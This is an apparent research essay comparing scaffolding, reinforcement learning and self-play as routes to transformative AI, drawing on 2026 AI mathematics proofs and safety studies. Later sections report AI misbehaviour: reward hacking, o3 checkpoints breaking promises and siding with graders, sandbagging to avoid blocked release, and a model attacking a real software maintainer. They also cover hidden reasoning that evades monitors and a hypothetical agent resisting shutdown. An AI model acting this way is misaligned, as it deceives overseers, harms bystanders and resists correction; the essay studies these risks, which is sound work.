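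Groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning and checked their work in Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof also used. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between groups, which researcher Dan Roberts compared to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The scaffold normally controls what each copy of a model sees, so the researchers were doing part of what a scaffold does.

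Claude has coordinated a team of subagents itself. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes how it improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in a day and a half, using about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens of output. After an initial run failed, Anthropic employees told it to "believe in yourself", an instruction that did not specify a workflow.

Developers can also train a model to manage a team of subagents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (2026), describes one method. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, learns through RL when to create subagents and which tasks to give them, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. Its reward depends mostly on the final result, but early in training it also gets a bonus for running subagents in parallel, because otherwise it tends to do all the work itself. Moonshot reports that a team of up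 to 100 subagents can finish a job as much as 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

In 2023 Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would obviously help, while Habryka expected developers to rely on end-to-end training with simple scaffolds. Kimi K2.5 combines the two approaches, since it learned how to split up tasks through end-to-end training.

### Three proofs

Lean can check every step of a finished proof, so the AI proofs of October and November 2026 are unusually solid evidence of what these systems can do, though much weaker evidence of how they work.

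The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems where finding the best answer is too hard, so people settle for a good one. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check.

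On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of 722 papers on 372 open mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal model, apparently the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and reports that the average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

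The average leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total was about 32 hours for each problem in the release. The average can also hide a few results that took much longer. If the Unique Games proof had taken 300 hours, it would have raised the average by less than one hour. Leech and colleagues note that one of the strongest results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computation. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

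The Unique Games proof comes with a complete Lean check. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found that the proof centers on a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction unlike the ones she knew. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed one of OpenAI's models to help her read it.

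**VP ≠ VNP** is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers that differ only in their signs. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that, over ordinary numbers, no arrangement of additions and multiplications gives a similarly fast way to calculate permanents.

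Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. An internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, as reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

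Two developers with separate models and software each solved a problem that had been open for 47 years, so the result is less likely to have depended on one company's special scaffold. The obvious explanation is the recipe they share. The short gap between the releases is weak evidence of when each company found its proof, because either could have held one back. The companies have not said how many agents worked on the problem or how much computation they used.

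The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any value can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

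The proof came out as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed it, expressing "full confidence", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Claude presumably wrote nearly all of the code, since there is too much for people to have typed by hand. There is no public information on how many copies of Claude worked on it or for how long.

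| Result | Agents | Computation | People's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours; millions of dollars | Carried ideas between groups | Lean |
| Unique Games (OpenAI) | One for most results in the release | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | Chose the problems | Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Helped with presentation | Lean, 73,000 lines |
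| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lean, 440,000 lines |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Guided the search | Lean, 17 million lines |

The biggest omission in both companies' accounts is training. Neither company has said how much RL it used on these models, which problems it trained them on, or whether they learned to write Lean inside the scaffolds they later used. TechSpot connects the Navier–Stokes proof with a wider effort to train models on pass-or-fail tasks. That connection is plausible, but how much the training contributed is still unknown.

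If, in OpenAI's September and October results, the same model needed 10,000 agents for one famous problem but a single agent for most of several hundred others, then a large team was not the main source of its mathematical ability. OpenAI had already found ten results in August with an early version of its Astra model, using tokens worth about $2,000 in total, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. These results favour the model's weights over the elaborate parts of the scaffold as the source of the ability. They don't favour RL over pretraining, because both shape the weights. "Single agent" may be slightly misleading, since OpenAI has described its Pro models as using parallel computation internally.

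### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, got its results in a different way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used general Gemini models that they had not trained for the task, and surrounded them with an evolutionary search. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt, and a language model proposes a change.
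3. An evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
4. The program goes into the database, where good and unusual programs are more likely to feature in later prompts.

The user supplies the starting program and the evaluator. After many thousands of rounds, the best program can be far better than anything the model would write in one attempt, even though the model's weights never change.

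AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Results on this kind of problem got clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary search. They also got worse when a single small language model replaced the usual mixture of models. The results therefore depended heavily on the scaffold, but the scaffold needed a good model to suggest the changes.

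This approach requires a score that rises gradually as the search gets closer to a solution. An almost correct multiplication scheme has a small error, which can be used to score it, but a half-finished proof of VP ≠ VNP has no such score. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release (21%). A program like AlphaEvolve could in principle search for a counterexample, because it is a single object, but most of the other results are general proofs. The better-trained models of 2026 work on a much wider range of problems than the evolutionary scaffold of 2025, which was powerful on one kind, and they use less scaffolding.

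AlphaEvolve, a scaffolded language model, also made training the next language model slightly faster. It sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

### Time horizons and AI-assisted research

The evaluator METR tracks a broader kind of work than proofs, mainly software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

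Task length rose from one hour to 27 hours in roughly 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months, so the pace has probably increased, though METR also changed its tasks. Under the simple formula for compounding errors, an agent that can handle tasks 27 times as long makes about one twenty-seventh as many uncorrected mistakes per step. Better weights or better checks could cause that reduction. METR's earlier comparison found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds over simple ones, so most of the improvement probably comes from the models.

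Two weeks earlier METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the speed-up.

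The AI systems that help with research are language models in scaffolds. They write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into training their successors. If this continues, scaffolded language models could lead to transformative AI mainly by improving training. Forecasters who favored reinforcement learning and those who favored scaffolds could then both reasonably claim to have been right.

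### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. RL with verifiable rewards should produce such a gap, and if the gap lasts, that route will have limited reach in most of the economy. An OpenAI researcher interviewed by Scientific American in 2025 similarly said that the tasks people associate with AGI will be loosely specified and hard to judge.

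The proofs show a small version of this gap. They are correct, which Lean can check, but clarity is a matter of judgement. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper barely readable, and the Riemann proof had no paper at all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already shown the same gap between correctness and clarity.

METR's findings fit only part of the claim. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so open-ended ability has not stalled, but it could still be falling further behind ability on checkable tasks. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months on checkable tasks and every seven months on open-ended ones, the ratio between them would double about every 7.4 months. METR would need equally good measurements of both kinds of task to find out whether this is happening, and good measurements are by definition scarce for hard-to-score tasks.

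*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on open-ended work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

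A rise of nearly 39 points in 13 months, on work that no program can score, is strong evidence that progress extends beyond checkable tasks. It does not refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because even the best model falls short on most of the projects. Freelance work is also easier to specify than most work. Each project has a client's brief, fixed files and a clear end, whereas a manager or a scientist often has to decide what the project should be.

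The index also cannot show why Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ. They come from the same company and probably ran in similar scaffolds, which would suggest that most of the difference comes from the models themselves. The stronger model could have had more RL, better pretraining, or more inference at high effort.

### The case for combining the routes

Many people in the field expect the first transformative systems to combine the two routes, perhaps with something new added. In a podcast interview quoted by the publication Transformer, Demis Hassabis gave even odds that a big idea or two is still missing, and said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". OpenAI is among the companies that benefit most from the current approach, and it has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), to study new designs.

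Possible missing ideas include learning after release and learning from much less data, as people do. According to Transformer, some speculate that a new paradigm is necessary but that AI might find it instead of people. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this more plausible, although speeding up well-specified research is a long way from inventing a new paradigm.

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that language models can only recombine what they have stored, and that truly new ideas require pairing them with a symbolic system, which manipulates explicit concepts by rules. The October proofs are some evidence against his first claim, since Moshkovitz, an expert on the subject, considered the code in the Unique Games proof completely new. They fit his second claim better. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked with Lean, a symbolic system, although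 Lean checks ideas and does not keep the evolving map of concepts that Cao wants.

The combined position is probably right as a description, but it predicts very little unless it specifies what each part contributes. A more useful version would make testable predictions, such as that a pretrained model without RL should make no progress on problems like VP ≠ VNP even with 10,000 copies, and that a model trained heavily with RL should do much worse if it has to answer immediately without tools. Nobody outside the companies can run either test on the models that produced these proofs.

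### Why finished systems cannot divide the credit

Suppose a company replaces both its model and its scaffold, and its score on some set of problems rises from 10% to 80%. The company could also test the two mixed pairs:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 20% |
| New weights | 40% | 80% |

If the weights change first, they add 30 points and the scaffold then adds 40. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 10 points and the weights then add 60. The weights' share of the 70-point gain is therefore 30 or 60, depending on the order. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages over the two orders and gives 45 points to the weights and 25 to the scaffold. This divides the credit fairly, but 30 of the points still appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together.

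Suppose an old model in an old scaffold scores 10%, and a new model in a new scaffold scores 80%. Outsiders usually see only these two scores, which don't show how much of the gain came from the model's weights and how much from the scaffold. If the new model scored 75% in the old scaffold and the old model scored 12% in the new one, the weights would be responsible for nearly all of the gain. If those two scores were swapped, the scaffold would be. Training a model inside its scaffold makes the gain even harder to attribute, because the new model may do badly in the old scaffold simply from lack of practice.

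Real systems have more than two parts, because both pretraining and RL shape the weights. Inference is easier to vary than training. After one of its models disproved a conjecture in geometry, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference. People's contributions are harder to vary. Alpöge can't repeat his search for the Riemann proof without already knowing the answer, and OpenAI can't remove the ideas its researchers carried between groups of agents.

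## How the route changes the risk of misaligned behaviour

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. In 2023 several researchers argued that scaffolded language models were less likely to be misaligned than systems shaped by reinforcement learning (RL). Most versions of this argument assume that the model inside the scaffold has had little RL. That is no longer true of the leading systems, so the argument needs checking against the agents developers now build.

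### Why a scaffolded model might be safer

The argument has four parts, and any of them can fail without the others.

People can read the steps a scaffolded model takes. In the library example, the model writes a search command, a test and a patch, and the scaffold records each one. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that overseers can also change such an agent's goal, because the goal is a sentence in a prompt. They can't read the computation that produces each sentence the model writes, but he expected it to be much less like an agent than the whole system is.

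Each step a scaffolded agent takes also imitates people. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. If a library told such an agent to reduce complaints about fines, the agent would probably look for the bug and leave the complaints form alone, because most people would do that. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, similarly told Transformer that a model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. He thought people may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models before systems that learn only from their own experience.

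The third part is that if scaffolds improve performance, developers can reach a given level of ability with a less capable model. Christiano worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other aim later. He thought the danger grew with the complexity of whatever developers optimise as a single unit, so it should be smaller when people design the connections between simple parts.

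Developers do not have to optimise a scaffolded agent for a measurable result, because they can describe its goal in words. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which can reward the wrong behaviour. Christiano wrote that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), a post written soon after OpenAI announced o3, argues that RL makes models less safe. RL rewards a model for planning ahead, which gives it a reason to deceive people strategically. It also removes the tendency for a model's abilities to stay near human level, and it reinforces any text that leads to the right answer, even if that text doesn't describe how the model got there. The post treats scaffolding and training as separate choices. It objects to open-ended RL that makes the underlying model more capable, but accepts systems that call a language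 model many times, and even RL from human feedback, which it says adds little ability.

Cotton-Barratt had also asked where an agent's drive towards a goal comes from. The model might be imitating a person who has goals, the scaffold might state a goal, or training might have selected for success at a task. He found selection the frightening case, because nobody would know exactly what goals the resulting system had. Most leading agents now combine this kind of training with a scaffold, which could undermine the scaffold's transparency, because a model with its own goals might misrepresent its reasoning in the text that people read.

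Leaving the model's weights unchanged would not remove this risk entirely. Cotton-Barratt warned that an intensive search for the scaffold that scores best on one fixed task could also select for hidden goals, with the parts of the system passing each other messages that mean more than they appear to.

### Two replies

Habryka replied that the end-to-end training he expected was one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to align it. He also doubted that the models of 2023 were simply imitating people. He thought that after RL from human feedback they pursued a messy mixture of aims, including flattering the user, and that the pressure to give short answers encouraged them to plan internally. Developers did adopt the training he expected, so Christiano's case now mostly describes agents that they could have built but didn't.

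Commenters on the 2024 post instead accepted that RL adds risk but thought the alternative could be worse. A developer who wants a more capable system can build a stronger network that answers without writing out its reasoning, or use RL to teach a weaker one to reason in writing. The second system does more of its reasoning in text that people can inspect. OpenAI's early reasoning models are examples of the second approach if, as SemiAnalysis reports, the company built them all on GPT-4o.

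The post's author replied that comparing systems of equal ability is a mistake, because the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of ability, and RL is what pushes models towards them. This objection is good if developers can still choose to stop, but if competition means that somebody will reach the same level anyway, the commenters' comparison is more useful. Another participant questioned whether the text shows the model's reasoning at all, and described a written chain of thought as a projection of reasoning that remains hidden in the network.

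The two sides agreed that the risk depends on the kind of RL. Training a model to answer mathematics questions seemed less dangerous to them than training it to achieve results in the world. Developers have since moved some way towards the second kind by training models on long tasks that involve using tools and changing files.

### From boat races to production training

The classic example of a flawed reward comes from OpenAI's early days. According to Transformer, researchers trained agents to race boats in a game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents were supposed to collect points on the way to the finish, but they drove in circles collecting them instead.

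In another experiment, the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal. The reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Preventing this would have required training levels with the coin in different places, rather than the better scoring rule that would have fixed the boat race.

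Neither agent had any information about what a race or a coin is for. The imitation argument relies on language models having this information to prevent such mistakes, but it has not been enough. DeepSeek had to limit its use of preference rewards because R1 learned to exploit them, and Anthropic has studied what happens to a model after it learns to cheat.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies, including Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which found that rewarding open cheating in training makes models misbehave more in situations unlike the training tasks. Researchers can partly reduce this effect with "inoculation prompting", in which they tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it is no longer disobedient. Even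 then, the model may still generalise in unwanted ways.

A game-playing agent that learns to steer a boat in circles to collect points has learned nothing about lying, but a language model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also become less trustworthy on other tasks. This is possibly because human writing connects cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. If that explanation is right, training on human data has a drawback as well as a benefit, since it gives a narrow fault more ways to spread to other behaviour.

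Good behaviour learned through RL can also generalise. In a separate project, OpenAI ran RL on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, and the model improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended to subjects outside the training scenarios and persisted when people pressed the model to misbehave. RL therefore does not always harm alignment, and much depends on what developers can reward accurately.

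### Models that side with their grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour, such as skipping a difficult test to make a program appear to work, while reward-seeking is a motive. A reward-seeking model chooses its actions by considering what its grader (the program or model that scores its work) will reward. It may never cheat if it believes the grader would penalise cheating. A model can also skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea that a grader exists.

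In ordinary tests, a reward-seeker can look the same as a model that aims to do what its developers intend. If one model fixes the library bug properly because the borrower asked, and another does so because it expects hidden tests, their patches could be identical. The models would behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the borrower wants.

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They wrote fake articles, textbooks and papers in which a grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. For a grader and a user who disagree about list comprehensions, a compact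 way of writing loops in Python, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the user prefers loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and the user prefers comprehensions).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points towards the grader's preference. A model that follows the user would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of about zero. The comparison needs two copies because documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, and subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels that effect.

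Models often recognise that they are being tested when the prompt states the grader's preference, although putting it there would have been much easier. One model wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Such reasoning makes a reward-seeker look loyal.

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a stretch of OpenAI's o3 training that used RL to increase ability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little. The model had become more responsive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

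Another experiment tested honesty, because code style is harmless. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then reached a point where it could not finish without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
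|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed graders wanted honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that RL had improved its character. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

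These results are direct evidence against the hope that a model keeps its human-like values through heavy RL. They are limited because OpenAI never released these checkpoints and the beliefs were artificial. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of them than before.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the same team's shorter account, describes tests of the method on models whose aims were known. The team trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the authority it was trained to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat. In one, the average gap on comprehensions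 was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the change was much smaller, which matched Redwood's impression that cheating was less ingrained in this model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. It found no sign that the training had made the model side with graders. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the habit to form, or something specific to OpenAI's training tasks may have encouraged it. With one positive case and one negative, it is too early to say that RL generally has this effect.

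### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Even endless RL might not produce a model that thinks about reward, because the model could learn a separate trick for every training task. The post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore when training would instead favour reasoning about the grader.

The model sorts each attempt at a task into those that involve thinking about reward and those that do not. Whichever kind succeeds more often becomes more common. To see how fast this can happen, suppose that 1% of attempts begin with thoughts about the grader and that these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two success rates, then after *n* rounds

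odds of thinking about the grader = (1/99) × (0.6/0.5)ⁿ.

The habit appears in about half of attempts after 25 rounds and in 99% after 50. If the success rates were equal, it would stay at 1%.

The post adds that both approaches improve with practice, and that practice on one task can help with others. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. If all of them are at one kind of task, a trick that works only for that task gets up to 10,000 rounds of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick gets at most 100 rounds, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can improve through all 10,000 attempts. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant when the tasks were varied enough, even if it started out rare.

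That result depends on the assumptions that thinking about the grader helps on average and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives do. The simulations also treat skill at the task itself as useless to a reward-seeker, which the post admits is unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning. If a reward-seeker has to learn the real task anyway, the extra work of thinking about the grader could be wasted. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks, so variety should favour general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

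Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops these ideas into a formal framework. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, divide the pressure that RL puts on a trait into measurable parts, and they tested the framework on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

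This is awkward for developers, because variety is also the standard way to stop a model from learning something too narrow. Moving the coin around during training teaches an agent to look for coins. But a reward-seeker already does well wherever the coin is, so training it on more varied tasks does not push it to change. Variety would help only if some of the added tasks rewarded what people want and punished attention to the grader, and no one has an easy way to write such tasks.

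### The UK test incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. During the test, the model sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when told the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

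Marblestone's argument concerns the values that models absorb from human writing. Mythos 5 had evidently absorbed enough to recognise the harm, but it acted anyway. Pretraining on human text teaches a model what people value more reliably than it makes the model act on those values.

We can't tell from this incident which route is riskier. Mythos 5 is a language model acting through tools, and it has presumably had a lot of RL. It could have behaved this way because it had learned to put the task above everything else, or because it was imitating a human attacker. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the scenario on versions of the model from before and after RL, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

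Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better values, or they may behave better when they suspect someone is watching, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning

The claim that people can read an agent's steps has held up better than the claim about imitation, at least on the surface. Researchers have learned a lot, much of it worrying, by reading models' chains of thought.

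OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks how o3's written reasoning changed during the same kind of training that Højmark and colleagues studied. "Metagaming" is its term for reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in engineering tests. Longer answers do not fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming kept rising while answers stayed about the same length.

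The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whoever might be judging it. OpenAI's researchers found these uses only by reading large amounts of text by hand. An automatic search for words like "reward" would have missed them. A familiar word with a new meaning can pass for ordinary English, so it is harder to notice than R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese.

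Readable text also doesn't always explain what the model did. OpenAI reports some cases of misaligned behaviour in which nobody could tell why the model had acted as it did from its chain of thought. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two checkpoints of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their attempts but took the action that favoured the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model took that action without mentioning graders. It may have had other reasons for doing so in some of these attempts.

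Safety training made the reasoning harder to interpret. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that it released:

- In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%.
- In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test where a high score would prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

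OpenAI does not know whether the first result, an apparent success, means that the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Training a model directly against such reasoning may teach it to avoid detection rather than to stop reasoning that way.

This doesn't mean that o3 had become malicious. OpenAI found no sign of the openly villainous persona seen in some badly trained models, and successful reward hacking stayed rare throughout this stretch of training. Metagaming is also uncommon in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of the model's sampled turns in ChatGPT.

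These findings partly support the commenters who preferred RL on written reasoning. If o3 had reasoned silently, researchers would have had a much harder time noticing that it was thinking about graders. But the commenters preferred this training because they expected the text to remain a good guide to the model's thinking, and this training seems to make it a worse one. Christiano's compromise, in which an overseer scores each step on its merits and not by its outcome, would remove some of the pressure to write whatever leads to a high score, but a model could still learn to write steps that please the overseer.

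### Learners that start without human data

A system that learned only from experience, like the one Silver's company intends to build, would lack most of what made scaffolded language models seem safe. It would have no human writing to imitate and might not think in a language people know, and its behaviour would depend almost entirely on its rewards. Marblestone told Transformer that alignment is probably more tractable in language models than in such a system. The article contrasts the boat race with what the same mistake would look like in an agent that runs a hospital or a power grid.

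Silver and Sutton give the example of a fitness agent whose reward is based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. A commenter on *Physics of RL* described three things that a very capable agent might do with this reward. It might suggest enjoyable exercise, as intended. It might force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off, which would score very well. Or it might take control of the reward signal and set it as high as possible, without needing the user. Nothing in the reward formula favours the intended behaviour over the other two.

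Silver and Sutton answer that the user's feedback would correct the formula. Byrnes replied in 2025 that their proposal leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved. Feedback is another signal that the agent can learn to influence, so a capable agent could earn good ratings by deceiving or pressuring the user. Correction works while the user can see what the agent is doing and can still change it. As the agent gets better at planning, people would need correction more, but it becomes less reliable.

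A system that learned from scratch might be safer for a while because of its ignorance. A language model's training data includes text about training, evaluations and people who cheat on them, so the model can infer that a grader exists. A system that started from nothing would have to discover this from experience. But if its rewards depended on people's reactions, it would have a strong incentive to learn about people, and it would learn what affects their ratings before it learned anything about why they care.

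There is little direct evidence on these questions. The boat and coin agents were small programs in simple games. AlphaZero did nothing harmful, but it could only choose moves on a board, and the rules defined exactly what its designers wanted. The byte-predicting network that Cowsik and colleagues trained without human data takes no actions. Nobody has built a general agent trained without human data that works among people, so researchers cannot yet give one the tests they gave o3. The language models tested so far already show some reward-seeking despite their human data, and no experiment has measured how much worse they would be without it.

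## What each answer implies for safety research and regulation

Safety research takes years to produce results and laws change slowly, so researchers and legislators have to act before they know which route will lead to the first transformative AI. Some of their options help in every case, while others help much less if the decisive gains come from a route they weren't designed for.

### If scaffolds supply the decisive gains

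If scaffolding is the route, engineers would make agents transformative by improving the software around models much like today's. Testing the model alone would be a poor guide to what the agent can do, so the most valuable research would test whole agents, including their tools, memory and permissions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, to predict ordinary performance, people who rank models should run each one in the scaffold customers will use. To find the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds and keep the best result.

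Testers would also have to separate real limits from failures that are easy to fix. If an agent fails at a cyberattack because it stops to ask an absent user a question, an attacker could fix that by adding a line to the prompt. A failure caused by misunderstanding the target's encryption would be harder to fix.

Readable reasoning would be especially valuable, so researchers could build monitors for it and find ways to keep messages between subagents in ordinary language. Cotton-Barratt's warning about hidden goals suggests that developers should choose scaffolds by their results on many kinds of task. Work on designing rewards and forecasts based on training computation would both lose value.

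### If reinforcement learning on language models does

The habits that matter would form during training, so research on rewards and training environments would become more important. For the library bug, developers could write hidden tests for many dates and prevent the model from editing them. They could also include some bugs that the model can't fix with the information it has, and reward it for reporting this instead of faking a repair.

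Researchers would need saved versions of a model from before, during and after RL. Apollo Research and OpenAI could measure o3's growing tendency to side with its grader only because they had such versions, which outside researchers rarely get. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, would become more useful if written reasoning became a worse guide to what models do. The chain of thought would still be useful, but researchers would need to learn which kinds of training make it misleading. Stating a harmless goal in the prompt would give much less protection, because training might have given the model a different goal.

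### If self-play without human data does

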